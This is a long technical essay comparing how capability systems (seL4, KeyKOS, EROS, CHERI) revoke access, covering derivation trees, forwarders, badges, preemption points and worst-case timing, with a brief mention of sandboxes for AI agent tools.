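# Revoking capabilities in seL4, KeyKOS, EROS and CHERI, and what it offers sandboxes for agent tools

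## What is a capability, and why is it hard to take one back?

An operating system has to control which programs may use resources such as files, memory, devices and channels to other programs. Most systems decide this by the identity of the user a program runs for. A smaller family of systems uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and carry the right to use it in stated ways. A program that holds no capability for an object cannot even name it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn defined the idea at MIT in 1966, and Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* describes the machines that used it over the next fifteen years. Later designs include KeyKOS, a commercial system of the 1980s, and EROS, a research system that took over much of its design. seL4 is a small kernel (the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware) of about 10,000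 lines of C. CHERI builds capabilities into the processor.

A text editor might need a spell checker to read one file, letter.txt. The editor gives the spell checker a capability with two parts, an identifier for the file and a set of access rights, here only "read". The spell checker presents the capability whenever it reads the file, and any attempt to write with it fails. The spell checker cannot change the capability to name another file or add a right, because only the kernel or the hardware can make or alter one. But it can copy the capability and give the copy to a third program, such as a dictionary it calls for rare words.

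Capabilities refer to different things in different systems. In seL4, a capability refers to a kernel object, which is something the kernel manages, such as a thread, a memory page or a message channel. Files are not kernel objects in seL4, so an ordinary program acts as the file server, and the spell checker would hold a capability for a message channel to that server. In CHERI, a capability refers to a range of memory, so the nearest equivalent in the example is a capability for a buffer into which some program has already loaded letter.txt.

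The usual alternative is an access control list, where the system stores the names of permitted users with the object. The owner ends someone's access by editing one entry, and that user's next request fails. *Capability-Based Computer Systems* compares the two schemes to a bank that guards a safe-deposit box with either a list of authorised people or keys. Crossing a name off the list always works, but a friend who returns a key may have copied it first. Similarly, the editor cannot see where the spell checker has put its copies or which programs have received them.

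Owners want to take access back because trust changes. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) gives the examples of an employee who leaves a company and a renter who is late with a payment. A newer example is the owner of a tool sandbox, the restricted environment in which a program called by an AI agent runs. The owner may want to withdraw access mid-session, for instance once the tool has read the one file it needed, or before it processes material from an untrusted website.

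Deleting a capability removes it from one place and leaves other copies alone. If the editor deletes its own capability for letter.txt, the spell checker can still read the file. Revocation, which is easy to confuse with deletion, withdraws authority that somebody has already given to others. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, by Cohen and Jefferson, describes the delete operation in Hydra, an operating system that Carnegie-Mellon University developed in the 1970s. The operation emptied one slot and did not affect the object, which could be destroyed only after every capability for it was gone.

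### Where a system keeps its capabilities

How hard it is to find copies of a capability depends a good deal on where programs may store them. Systems use two storage arrangements, both meant to stop a program from making a capability out of ordinary data.

In seL4, KeyKOS and EROS, the kernel keeps capabilities apart from data. The current *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) calls this a segregated, or partitioned, capability system. Each capability occupies its own slot in a kernel-protected table. A program never has access to the capability's bits. It passes the slot's address to the kernel, which checks the rights of the capability stored there. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the same separation in KeyKOS and EROS, where reading or writing a capability is a different operation from reading or writing data.

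CHERI lets programs store capabilities alongside ordinary data in any data structure. It marks each genuine capability with a validity tag, a hidden bit that ordinary instructions cannot set. If a program overwrites part of a capability with data, the hardware clears the tag, and the result can no longer be used as a capability. Tagging predates CHERI. Redell chose one-bit tags for the hypothetical system in his thesis. Hydra's designers also knew of tags, but their PDP-11 minicomputer lacked them, so they gave each object one part for data and a separate list for capabilities.

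The difference matters for revocation. When capabilities live in kernel tables, a program must ask the kernel to copy one, so the kernel can record the copy. Under tagging, a program copies a capability with the same kind of instruction it uses to copy a number, and nothing records the copy. Redell thought that letting programs copy capabilities freely already made it impractical to update every capability for an object, and that mixing capabilities with data made it harder still.

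### Three strategies and five tests

The systems compared here handle this problem in three ways. seL4 records the copies in a capability derivation tree, and revoking a capability removes everything derived from it. KeyKOS and EROS can route access through something the grantor can disable, such as a forwarding object that passes requests on until somebody destroys it. CHERI systems sweep memory for the copies and clear the tags of stale capabilities.

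Comparing mechanisms this different requires a fixed set of questions. Redell ended his survey of existing systems with a list of goals for revocation, and Cohen and Jefferson drew up a similar list of issues for Hydra. The five tests used here come from those two lists and from objections raised in the same works.

1. Does it reach one holder only? The editor may want to cut off the spell checker while a printing program goes on reading the file. Revocation that can do this is selective. Redell added a complication. The dictionary program may hold two capabilities for letter.txt, one from the spell checker and one from the printing program, and revoking what the spell checker received ought to disable only the former. Strictly, then, selective revocation ends a grant, and a holder with a second source keeps its access.

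2. Does it reach onward copies? If the spell checker has passed its capability to the dictionary, ending the spell checker's access alone achieves little, since the dictionary can read the file on its behalf. Revocation is transitive if it also ends access through every copy that the holder passed on.

3. How soon does it take effect? Redell's first goal was that it should be immediate. Cohen and Jefferson asked what happens otherwise, and in particular whether the revoker has a way of learning when the access has really ended.

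4. Is it complete? A usable copy may survive in a processor register, in a message on its way between two programs, or inside an operation that had already begun. Completeness here concerns access only. Cohen and Jefferson point out that a reader may have copied the contents to a printer before the revocation, and nothing inside the computer can bring the paper back.

5. Who may order it? Some schemes reserve the power to the object's owner. Redell wanted any program that had distributed a capability to be able to revoke what it had distributed, and nothing beyond that, so that the spell checker could cut off the dictionary without being able to touch the printing program.

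### Redell, Hydra and the claim that capabilities are irrevocable

Redell's thesis begins its treatment of revocation by explaining why a program's access cannot be reduced just by sending it a weaker capability. Suppose the editor has given the spell checker a capability to read and write letter.txt and later needs to limit it to reading. Sending a second, read-only capability does not ensure this, because the spell checker may have kept the first one.

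He then considered the possible remedies. A caretaker program can stand between holder and object and refuse requests on the owner's instructions, but every access then requires a call to another program, and for a segment of memory that call is likely to take far longer than the access itself. The editor could search the spell checker's memory, provided it had control of that program and stopped it first. Otherwise the capabilities are "moving targets", and some may already have been passed to programs that the editor does not control. A flag that forbids copying would remove the need to search, but a program could then no longer pass the capability as an argument when it calls another program, which is much of what capabilities are for. The owner can also change the object's identifier. This is a single, fast operation, but it fails the selectivity test because it invalidates all outstanding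 capabilities.

The remedy he liked best was indirection through a small segment of memory that he called a link. The editor creates a link, stores in it a read-only capability for letter.txt, and gives the spell checker a special "indirect" capability for the link. When the spell checker uses this, the system follows it to the link and carries out the access with the capability inside, but never lets the spell checker take that inner capability out. The editor revokes access by destroying the link. The spell checker may add its own link before it passes access to the dictionary. The dictionary then has only the rights that every link in the chain allows, and either the editor or the spell checker can cut the chain by destroying its own link. This scheme does well on the five tests. Redell complained that it needed a separate small segment for each revocable grant and that the system had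 to follow a chain on each access. He also worried about safety, since a careless program could build a chain that led back to itself.

He therefore proposed to move the mechanism into the base system and to treat the capabilities for one object as a family tree, in which revoking rights from a capability also removes them from all its descendants. His specification of the effect is neat. Let Ca be a capability, Cb a copy of it, and P a set of rights. The two sequences

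- revoke P from Ca, then copy Ca to Cb
- copy Ca to Cb, then revoke P from Ca

must leave the same rights in place. Revocation thus produces the state that would have resulted if the grantor had weakened the capability before copying it. Whatever the holder did with it in the meantime stands.

A drawback of the tree is that it needs two kinds of copying, and the grantor must choose between them when making a copy. One kind produces an equal, which shares the original's power to revoke, and the other produces a dependent child, which can be revoked. The grantor therefore has to judge in advance which grants it might later need to revoke. Redell recommended the revocable kind whenever there was any doubt.

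Hydra's designers adopted a variant of Redell's indirection, in which an alias sat between a capability and its object and transparently passed accesses through. A holder with the appropriate right could break the link between alias and object and later restore it. Cohen and Jefferson considered adding a way to withdraw only some rights, but decided that it would clutter the design. Part of their reasoning was that a user who carelessly grants write access to an untrustworthy program has probably neglected to set up an alias too. This is a fair objection to every scheme that revokes access by breaking a link, because the link must be in place before the grant. Revoking access by searching for copies of the capability doesn't require the grantor to set anything up in advance.

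Their account also shows that "immediate" revocation can be delayed. When a trusted Hydra subsystem operated on an object, it bypassed the alias and obtained a capability for the object itself, so that a revocation would not leave a file half updated. The access therefore lasted until the operation finished, and Hydra could not notify the revoker when it did. Part of this was still only a design, because the aliases were unfinished when Cohen and Jefferson wrote.

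Despite this work, the belief spread that capability systems cannot revoke access. In *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control*, Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001) wrote that if one models capabilities as unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues called this the irrevocability myth and answered it with a construction they credit to Redell. Alice wants to lend Bob her access to Carol. She creates a pair of forwarders, F and R, gives Bob a capability for F, and keeps R. Messages that Bob sends to F pass through R to Carol. To revoke access, Alice tells R to drop its reference to Carol, which makes F useless to Bob and to anyone he has passed it to.

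In their reply, Miller and colleagues grant that capabilities themselves are not literally revocable. Bob still holds his capability for F, and Alice has revoked only the access to Carol that F used to give. They also accept that the supposed myth is true in a simpler model, in which capabilities are copyable keys and the locked resources cannot hold keys themselves. That model has no room for a forwarder like F, which has to be a resource for Bob and also hold access to Carol. So the disagreement is mostly about which model describes real systems, and Miller and colleagues' model describes seL4, KeyKOS and EROS better.

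Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, objected in a mailing-list reply also headed *Capability Myths Demolished* that one can "demolish" any myth with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice (Gutmann, 2015). His objection goes too far on revocation, since Miller and colleagues could name the CAP-III computer as an implementation of Redell's method, and KeyKOS and EROS as systems that cache the result of following the indirection, so that most accesses are quick. It does give some reason to want measurements, which their paper does not supply.

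The paper also states that a forwarder works only if objects interact through messages that a generic intermediary can pass on. A spell checker that asks a file server for the next line meets this condition. If the text is already in the spell checker's own memory, it reads the text with ordinary load instructions and sends no messages for a forwarder to intercept. CHERI's capabilities govern this second kind of access, so its designers had to look for the copies of a capability instead.

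## How does seL4 keep track of every copy of a capability?

seL4's record of copies, the capability derivation tree, closely resembles the family tree that Redell proposed. The children of a capability are the capabilities that programs made from it. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes every descendant, whichever program's table it is in, and leaves the capability itself in place. The revoker doesn't have to know who holds the copies, and it needs no access to their tables.

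seL4 uses the same tree to check when a piece of memory is free for reuse. Much of the tree's design follows from that second use, so it helps to start with memory.

### Untyped memory

Unlike most kernels, seL4 doesn't set aside memory for its own records when a program asks for a service that needs them. At boot, the kernel takes the memory it needs for its own code, data and stack, creates one initial thread, and gives that thread capabilities for all the remaining memory. This memory is untyped, meaning that no kernel object occupies it yet. A program with a capability for an untyped region can ask the kernel to retype some of it into threads, pages, message channels, tables of slots or smaller untyped regions. The program specifies the type and number of objects and supplies an empty slot for each new capability. It starts with full authority over the new objects and can pass on all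 or part of that authority.

Retyping would be dangerous if two objects could share memory. For example, if a page that a program may write to overlapped the kernel's record of a thread, the program could rewrite the record. Elkaduwe's (2010) doctoral thesis on seL4's memory design, *A Principled Approach To Kernel Memory Management*, therefore requires new objects to lie wholly inside the region and not to overlap. The kernel must also check the tree to make sure that no older object is still using the space. Every capability for an object inside a region descends from the region's untyped capability, so if the untyped capability has no children, no object is using the region.

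In Elkaduwe's prototype, the kernel retyped a region only when it was empty. The current kernel can also add objects to a partly used region. Grosvenor and Walker explain that it keeps a watermark for each untyped capability, which records how much of the region it has already allocated, and places new objects above that mark. It moves the mark back to the start only when programs have deleted all capabilities for the earlier objects. A program can reclaim the whole region by revoking the untyped capability, which deletes all of those capabilities at once.

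### Which operations add an entry

Programs manage their capabilities through a few operations. Some create a capability, which adds an entry to the tree, while others only move an existing one.

| Operation | Effect | New entry in the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Retype | Creates objects in untyped memory, with one capability for each | Yes, as children of the untyped capability |
| Copy | Duplicates a capability, keeping its badge | Yes |
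| Mint | Duplicates a capability, optionally with fewer rights or a new badge | Yes |
| Move | Shifts a capability to another slot | No |
| Mutate | Shifts a capability and can change one setting on the way | No |
| Rotate | Shifts two capabilities among three slots in a single step | No |

Sending a capability in a message also adds an entry, because the receiver gets a copy and the sender keeps its own.

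The manual's passage on memory reuse lists mutate among the operations that produce children, but its description of the operation has the capability moving without a copy. The description is correct about the move, but it also describes mutate as reducing rights. Jones, in *Uses and description for seL4_CNode_Mutate?*, a message to the seL4 developers' mailing list, pointed out that the call has no parameter for rights. Jones also tried to add a badge with it and got an error. Beyond a plain move, mutate can only adjust a prefix that the kernel uses when it looks up slot addresses. Klein (2021), in *Removing CNode_Mutate*, proposed dropping the operation for this reason, but the 2026 manual still includes it.

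### A tree stored as a list

seL4 has no store of memory from which to allocate the tree's nodes, so Elkaduwe put each node in the slot of the capability it describes. A slot takes four machine words, two for the capability and two for its place in the tree. Slots in the current kernel are still this size (16 bytes on 32-bit machines and 32 bytes on 64-bit ones). A program that wants a copy has to provide an empty slot, which already has room for the tree entry, so the kernel cannot run out of memory while recording the copy.

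Two words are too few for separate pointers to a parent, a sibling and a child, so the prototype flattened the tree into a circular, doubly linked list, where each entry points only to the entries before and after it. The list is in pre-order, so each capability comes directly before its descendants, and one child's whole branch comes before the next child. Each entry also stores its depth in the tree, because the list alone would lose the nesting.

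Suppose that the editor has put the text of letter.txt into a page of memory and given copies of the page's capability to the spell checker and the printing program. The spell checker has made a further copy for the dictionary. If the editor created this page and a second one by retyping region U once, the tree in the prototype could look like this:

```
U        untyped region                      depth 0
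├─ P1    page, held by the editor            depth 1
│  ├─ P2    copy, held by the spell checker  depth 2
│  │  └─ P3    copy, held by the dictionary  depth 3
│  └─ P4    copy, held by the printer        depth 2
└─ Q1    second page, held by the editor     depth 1
```

The kernel stores it as the list

U(0) → P1(1) → P2(2) → P3(3) → P4(2) → Q1(1) → back to U

To find the descendants of a capability, the kernel starts at its entry and moves right while each entry's depth is greater than the starting depth. From P1, at depth 1, it passes P2, P3 and P4 and stops at Q1, whose depth is also 1. From P2 it finds only P3, because P4 has the same depth as P2. So if the editor revokes P1, the other three programs lose the page, and if the spell checker revokes P2, only the dictionary loses it.

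Checking whether a region is empty takes a single comparison. The entry to the right of U is P1, which is deeper than U, so the region is not empty. If the next entry were at the same depth as U or shallower, U would have no children and the kernel could safely allocate from it.

The kernel must also detect when a program deletes the last capability for an object, because it then has to destroy the object and remove its own references to it. For example, it has to take a deleted thread off the scheduling queue. Many systems count references for this purpose, but some kernel objects, such as page tables, have no room for a count. Elkaduwe used the order of the list instead. The kernel keeps all capabilities for the same object together, so a capability is the last one if neither of its neighbours refers to the same object. In the example, once programs have deleted P2, P3 and P4, the neighbours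 of P1 are U and Q1, so P1 is the last capability for the first page. Q1 is the last capability for the second page even before those deletions, because its neighbours are P4 and, since the list is circular, U.

The prototype's depth field had seven bits, which limited the tree to 128 levels. Storing a true tree would have removed the limit, but Elkaduwe did not pursue this because every capability would have needed more space. Experience with systems running on seL4 also suggested that 128 levels were enough.

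seL4 still uses the list, which Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026) describe in *seL4*, a university lecture from June of that year, as a doubly linked list inside the capabilities. The depth field seems to be gone. Indan (2024) explained on the mailing list that the kernel works out whether an entry is a child from the type and data of the capability and the object. In a follow-up message, Indan (2024) knew of no detailed design paper on the flattening and recommended reading the source code.

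This can work for untyped memory because an object inside a region must descend from the region's capability, so the addresses are enough to show the relationship. Most other types now have very little nesting to record.

### Where a new copy goes

Elkaduwe's prototype had two copying operations, which match the two that Redell wanted. Mint made the copy a child of its source, so a program holding the source could revoke the copy. Imitate made the copy a sibling of its source, with equal authority. The program making the copy chose which operation to use.

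In current seL4, the position of a copy depends on the type of capability and on whether the source is itself a copy. The capability a program receives when it creates an object is the original. The 2026 manual lists these rules.

- An ordinary original can have one level of derived copies below it. If a program copies one of those, the new capability becomes its sibling.
- Capabilities for endpoints (seL4's name for message channels) and for notifications (objects for sending simple signals) can have one more level. When a program mints a badge onto an unbadged capability, the result counts as a new original and can have its own level of copies.
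- A copy of an untyped capability is always a child of its source, at any depth.

A few capabilities cannot be copied. One example is the reply capability, which lets a server answer a single request.

The special rule for untyped memory lets the kernel check that a region is empty without a potentially long search. Suppose a program could make two sibling copies of an untyped capability, U2 and U3. U2 might have no children even though somebody had used U3 to create objects in the same memory. To find out, the kernel would have to climb to their common parent and search every branch below it. The prototype avoided this by letting a program pass on an untyped region only in a way equivalent to retyping it into a region of the same size. The current kernel returns an error if a program tries to copy an untyped capability that already has children. Capabilities for one whole region therefore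 form a single line of descent.

### A can revoke C, but B cannot

The rule for ordinary capabilities is awkward for any program that passes on a capability it has received. Jones (2015) described the problem on the seL4 mailing list, in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, using three threads called A, B and C. A holds the original capability for an object and gives a copy to B. B then makes a copy for C.

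```
Elkaduwe's prototype        seL4 today

A                           A
└─ B                        ├─ B
   └─ C                     └─ C
```

In the prototype, with both copies made by mint, B could revoke C's capability and anything C had derived from it, without affecting other copies that A had handed out. In current seL4, B's and C's capabilities are siblings. A can still revoke both, but B can only delete its own copy. If B calls revoke on its capability, C's is unaffected, because B's capability has no children.

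If A is the editor, B the spell checker and C the dictionary, the editor can remove every copy with one revoke, however widely the dictionary shares the capability, because all the copies stay in the level below the editor's original. But the spell checker cannot lend the page to the dictionary to check one word and then take it back. Redell wanted every distributor to have that kind of control.

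The printing program's copy is at the same level as the others, so the editor cannot revoke the spell checker's access without also ending the printing program's. For an ordinary capability, revocation in seL4 is therefore transitive but not selective. The prototype would have let the editor avoid this by minting an intermediate copy for each client, keeping it, and giving the client a child of that copy. Today's tree does not allow this because it has only a single level for these copies.

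A supervisor that set up the programs could instead delete the spell checker's copy and leave the printing program's alone. In seL4, a program can manage the contents of another program's table of slots if it has a capability for that table. To delete any copy the spell checker had passed on to the dictionary, the supervisor would also need to control the dictionary's table and find the right slot in it.

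### What badges and separate memory restore

For message channels, badges make up for much of this. A badge is a number that the kernel fixes to a capability and delivers with each message, so that the receiver can tell which capability the sender used. The file server in the example would hold the original capability for its own channel and mint a badge for each client. It would keep the badged capabilities and hand out copies:

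```
E        channel, no badge     held by the file server
├─ E7    badge 7               held by the file server
│  ├─ copy                     held by the spell checker
│  └─ copy                     held by the dictionary
└─ E8    badge 8               held by the file server
   ├─ copy                     held by the printing program
   └─ copy                     held by the dictionary
```

The dictionary has received one capability from the spell checker and another from the printing program. When the server revokes E7, the kernel deletes the copies with badge 7, including the one the spell checker passed on. The copies with badge 8 remain, so the dictionary keeps the access it got from the printing program. This meets even Redell's strict version of the selectivity test.

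The server must plan ahead if it might want to revoke one program's access but not another's. If it gives the spell checker and the printing program copies of the same capability, it can later revoke both or neither. Searching for copies was meant to spare the grantor any setup before a grant, but in seL4 it does so only if the grantor is willing to revoke everyone's access at once.

Badges can also let an intermediary revoke what it grants. The server can put E7 itself into the spell checker's table instead of sending a copy. The spell checker's capability then counts as an original, so the copy it makes for the dictionary is a child that it can revoke. The server can revoke both capabilities through E, but that would also cut off the printing program. To remove only the capabilities with badge 7, somebody with control of the spell checker's table would have to revoke E7 there and then delete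 it.

Another possibility is to give the spell checker an unbadged capability and let it mint its own badges for the programs it calls. This only makes sense if the server trusts the spell checker, because a program that can choose badges can choose one that belongs to another client, and the server would mistake its requests for that client's. A badged capability prevents this because, as Reusch and colleagues note, nobody can change or remove a badge once it is set.

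Pages have no badges, so an intermediary that shares memory needs a different way to revoke access. The editor can give the spell checker a small untyped region. The spell checker creates a page there, copies the relevant text into it, and gives the dictionary a copy of the page's capability. Because the spell checker holds the page's original capability, it can revoke the dictionary's access at any time. The editor keeps the capability the region came from, and revoking that capability removes the spell checker's region and everything in it.

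The drawback is that the dictionary reads a duplicate of the text, which takes memory and time to copy. Later changes to the editor's page don't reach the dictionary unless the spell checker copies them over. The editor could separate the spell checker from the printing program in the same way, by giving each its own region and duplicate, with the same drawbacks.

### Why seL4 dropped the deeper tree

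Jones asked the developers why they had given up the thesis's regular tree, since its 128-level limit had caused no trouble. Gerwin Klein and Kevin Elphinstone, who both worked on seL4's design and verification, replied.

Klein remembered two reasons for supporting deep levels only for untyped memory and endpoints. Some types of capability didn't have enough spare bits to store a depth, and nobody had yet designed user programs that needed deep levels for anything else. The developers kept one level for the other types so that a server could manage capabilities on behalf of its clients.

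Elphinstone added that a limit of a few levels, set by whatever bits were free, would have been worse than no nesting, because programs would have failed unexpectedly when they reached it. He saw some elegance in a model with zero or one level, and perhaps in one with effectively unlimited levels. This helps explain why the thesis's 128 levels were not simply available to the main kernel. Elkaduwe's measurements came from a separate prototype built on an older microkernel, which Elphinstone pointed out could keep changing after the main kernel had to stop changing for verification. He also recalled that the thesis's use case was running a modified version of Linux on top of the kernel, which processors now support better in hardware.

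Jones had also wondered about a security reason. If a program can see that a copy fails at the maximum depth, two programs that are not supposed to communicate might use such failures as a signal. Jones had no specific attack in mind, and neither developer gave this as a reason for the change.

Klein wrote that the design had worked for everything the developers wanted to do, but that it lacked "elegance and regularity" and the idea of regular deep levels was still appealing. An experimental branch of the kernel already contained an alternative without these restrictions, the "searchable" derivation tree. Klein would have liked to adopt it, but he expected verifying it to take a fair amount of effort, and the developers were waiting for a pressing reason or for funding.

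Elkaduwe's thesis gives some idea of the effort needed to replace the derivation tree. The proof that connects two of seL4's formal models ran to about 105,000 lines, and about 21.5% of them dealt with kernel memory management, including parts of the tree. The verification team had needed 1.5 to 2 person-years to repair the proofs after adding a single new call that affected many parts of the kernel. Neither figure is an estimate for replacing the tree, but every copy, deletion and allocation involves the tree, so replacing it would probably take a fair amount of work.

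The lack of a use case is the weaker of Klein's two reasons, because one appeared soon afterwards. Gacek (2017), in *Deriving and Revoking IRQControl caps*, reported wanting to give a program the capability for one hardware interrupt and revoke it later. This was impossible because that capability is already derived. Neither of the usual remedies helps, because interrupt capabilities don't take badges, and an interrupt handler in Elkaduwe's design is a dummy object that uses no memory, so there is no separate region to revoke.

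That case evidently wasn't pressing enough to change the one-level rule. The manual for version 15.0.0, from March 2026, still states the rule in the words Jones quoted from version 1.3 in 2015. The June 2026 lecture by Reusch and colleagues shows the same structure, with an original and its derived copy for ordinary objects and a level of badges for endpoints.

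## What does a revoke in seL4 cost, and what has been proved about it?

To revoke a capability, seL4 deletes its descendants one at a time. If the editor revokes P1, its original capability for the page that holds letter.txt, the kernel works through a loop:

1. It looks at the entry to the right of P1 in the list. If that entry is not a descendant of P1, the revoke is finished.
2. If it is a descendant, the kernel checks whether it is the last capability for its object.
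3. If it is the last one, the kernel destroys the object.
4. The kernel empties the slot and unlinks the entry from the list.
5. It checks whether a hardware interrupt is waiting. If not, it goes back to step 1.

The page survives this revoke because P1 remains, so none of the three copies the loop deletes is the last capability to the page. If the editor revokes U, the untyped capability it used to make the page, the loop also deletes P1 and Q1, and the kernel destroys both pages.

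Steps 1, 2 and 4 take roughly the same time for every capability, because the kernel only looks at neighbouring entries. Step 3 varies much more. To destroy a message channel, the kernel has to wake every thread waiting on it. To destroy a table of slots, it has to delete every capability in the table, and some of those may be the last ones for other objects. The time for a revoke is therefore roughly

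number of descendants × time to remove one
+ time to destroy each object that has lost its last capability
+ time lost to interrupts

Revoking a page that three programs share takes little work, but revoking the memory from which a supervisor built a sandbox takes longer, because the kernel has to take apart every thread, table and page inside the sandbox. A hostile holder can also lengthen a revoke by making many copies of a capability, but each copy needs its own slot, so the memory the holder can use for tables limits how many it can make. At 32 bytes per slot, one mebibyte of tables has room for 32,768 capabilities.

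### Interrupts and half-destroyed objects

seL4 switches interrupts off while it runs and looks for them only at chosen places, called preemption points. Step 5 is one of these. Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, explain the choice. A kernel that allows interrupts almost anywhere can typically respond within tens or hundreds of processor cycles, but it is very hard to prove anything about code that may stop at any instruction. With a few preemption points, the proof has to deal with only a few intermediate states.

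When the kernel finds an interrupt at a preemption point, it abandons the call and handles the interrupt. The next time the revoking thread runs, it makes the same call again. This repeats little work, because the copies that the kernel has already deleted are no longer in the tree. Blackham and colleagues add that the kernel always completes one iteration of a loop before it can be preempted, so a stream of interrupts cannot prevent all progress.

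Destroying a table of slots takes more care, because the kernel may have to stop after emptying only part of the table. The kernel replaces the last capability for the table with one called a zombie, which marks the table as partly destroyed. Li (2021), in *two questions about cteDelete of sel4 kernel 12.0.0*, asked what happens if an interrupt arrives at this stage. Klein answered that the zombie tracks the deletion's progress, and that the restarted call finds the zombie and continues from there. The kernel handles threads in the same way, since they also hold capabilities.

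Tables can refer to one another, even in a circle, so the kernel does not follow every reference when it destroys one. If table A holds the last capability for table B and the kernel destroys A, it moves that capability into B itself, where no program can reach it, and leaves most of B's contents alone. Klein said that this is safe and does not leak memory, because a program can still recover the memory by revoking the untyped capability that covers it. But an object whose last capability is in B continues to exist until a program does so. Grosvenor and Walker advise deleting the innermost tables first.

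Interruptions can also delay the effect of a revoke. If an interrupt arrives after the kernel has deleted the spell checker's copy, the dictionary may run and can still read the page with its own copy, or even make another. The new copy also goes into the tree below P1, so the kernel will find it when the revoke resumes. That may not be soon, because seL4 always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. A supervisor with a lower priority than the program it is trying to cut off may have to wait for as long as that program stays busy. A supervisor that needs prompt revocation should have the higher priority, and it should treat access as ended only once the call has returned successfully.

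### What happens to pages, messages and threads

For most objects, deleting one of several capabilities has no effect on the object, but pages are an exception. Before a program can read a page with ordinary load instructions, it has to map the page, which means giving it an address in the program's memory. Each page capability stores the details of its own mapping, and the kernel needs those details to undo it, so it removes the mapping whenever it deletes the capability. Thomas Sewell, another seL4 developer, explained this on the mailing list in 2017, correcting Klein, who had told a user that the kernel removes a mapping only along with the last capability for the page. Once the revoke has deleted the spell checker's copy of the capability, the spell checker can no longer read letter.txt at the mapped address.

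Revoking a page table, which holds the mappings for a range of addresses, is weaker because, as Grosvenor and Walker note, it unmaps the pages but leaves the capabilities for them in place. A program that still has another page table could map the same pages again. Revoking an untyped capability removes all access to the objects in a region but does not necessarily erase their contents. The kernel clears the memory when a program next creates objects there.

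Revoking a capability for a message channel does not always cancel messages already sent with it. A thread that sends a message waits in a queue until the server is ready to receive it. According to Data61's *CSpace_D* (2020), the part of seL4's formal specification that covers these operations, deleting a channel capability cancels the waiting messages only if it was the last capability for the channel. So if the file server revokes E7, its capability with badge 7, it will still receive any request that the spell checker had already queued, with badge 7 attached.

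To deal with this, seL4 has a separate call that cancels every waiting send with a given badge. The server should revoke E7 before making this call, because the specification makes the cancelled threads restart and try to send again. After the revoke, they find an empty slot and fail, but if the server cancelled first, they could rejoin the queue before it revoked. The server still holds E7 after the revoke, so it can use it to name the badge in the cancel call. Neither call recalls a request that the server has already received, which the server has to finish or refuse itself.

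A program keeps running after its capabilities are revoked, so the spell checker continues without access to the file. The kernel stops a thread for good only when it deletes the last capability for that thread. A supervisor that created the spell checker's thread from a region of untyped memory can stop the thread for good by revoking the region.

### Two cases in which a revoke stops part way

Grosvenor and Walker name two situations in which a revoke may end before removing every descendant. Both arise when a program revokes something it depends on.

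In the first case, the revoke deletes the last capability for the thread that is carrying it out, or a table containing that capability. The kernel then destroys the thread, so it can't finish the call. This could happen if the editor revoked the untyped region its own thread was made from.

In the second, the revoke deletes the table that holds the capability being revoked. If the editor kept U in a table made from U's own memory, the kernel would destroy that table partway through the revoke, along with the authority to finish it. A comment in Data61's specification says that "wonderful things happen" in this case.

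In either case, holders of copies that the kernel has not yet reached can go on using them. The manual tells designers to rule out both situations when they lay out the system. A sandbox supervisor can do this simply by keeping its thread, its tables and the capability it will revoke outside the memory it gives to the sandbox.

### How long can a revoke hold up everything else?

Researchers have measured seL4's response to interrupts more thoroughly than revoke. Their figures give the longest time the kernel can run without checking for an interrupt. A whole revoke may contain many intervals between checks, most of them far shorter than that maximum.

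Blackham and colleagues calculated this limit in 2011 for a BeagleBoard-xM, a small computer with an 800 MHz ARM Cortex-A8 processor. They switched off its second-level cache, which their tools could not model, and its branch prediction. They first found operations with no limit, mainly in the code that creates and deletes objects. After they added preemption points there and changed the scheduler, the longest system call took at most 1,634.8 microseconds. Delivering the interrupt to a program could take another 104.7 microseconds, for a total of about 1.74 milliseconds.

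The longest stretch came from deleting an ASID pool, an object that manages up to 1,024 address spaces. The kernel has to clear the processor's stored address translations for each one. Most of the other long stretches also came from creating, deleting or resetting objects. In a system that allowed only messages and scheduling once it was running, the worst total fell to 492.1 microseconds. Such a system could not use revoke, so the larger figure is the relevant one here.

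These limits are conservative. When the researchers ran the longest path on the real board, it took 305.2 microseconds, less than a fifth of the calculated time. The calculation had to assume poor cache performance throughout, and it may have included combinations of steps that cannot occur. The measured time doesn't replace the limit, because the researchers could not force the caches into their worst state.

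Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012), in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*, then reduced the worst-case system call time from 3,851 to 332 microseconds. The starting figure is probably not comparable with the lower 2011 result, because even a page fault, which involves no deletion, took up to about 395 microseconds before the 2012 changes, against 175.5 in 2011. This suggests a different processor or timing model, so the roughly twelvefold improvement within the 2012 study is safer to cite.

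Much of the gain came from breaking long operations into small steps that each leave the kernel in a consistent state. For example, when the kernel destroys a channel, it now disables it first so that no new threads can join the queue. It then wakes the waiting threads one by one and can stop between any two of them. Cancelling the sends for one badge is harder because the channel stays in use, and other threads keep joining the queue while the kernel searches it. The researchers considered a balanced tree and a hash table for this, but kept the linked list because it needed only gradual changes to the code.

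Each new preemption point requires more proof work. About 80% of the properties in seL4's proof state that operations preserve certain facts about the kernel, and a half-finished operation may make one of those facts false. Blackham and colleagues put the effort of re-verifying a single change, which let the kernel pause while creating a batch of objects, at about nine person-months. The benefit of further preemption would be limited, because Blackham, Tang and Heiser (2012) found in *To preempt or not to preempt, that is the question* that a kernel of seL4's kind can come within a factor of two of the interrupt latency of a fully preemptible one.

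In 2011 the researchers entered the maximum number of iterations for all 56 loops in the kernel by hand, and a mistake could have made the result too low. *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS* (Sewell, Kam and Heiser, 2017) made the analysis more trustworthy by determining all the loop limits automatically. None of these studies reports how long a revoke takes with ten descendants or with ten thousand. Anyone who needs that number would have to measure it on their own hardware, with the kinds of objects they intend to revoke.

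### What the proofs establish

seL4's central proof is of functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what a formal specification allows. Blackham and colleagues gave its size in 2012 as about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, after 25 person-years of work. One consequence is that every system call eventually returns, so a revoke cannot get stuck in an endless loop inside the kernel.

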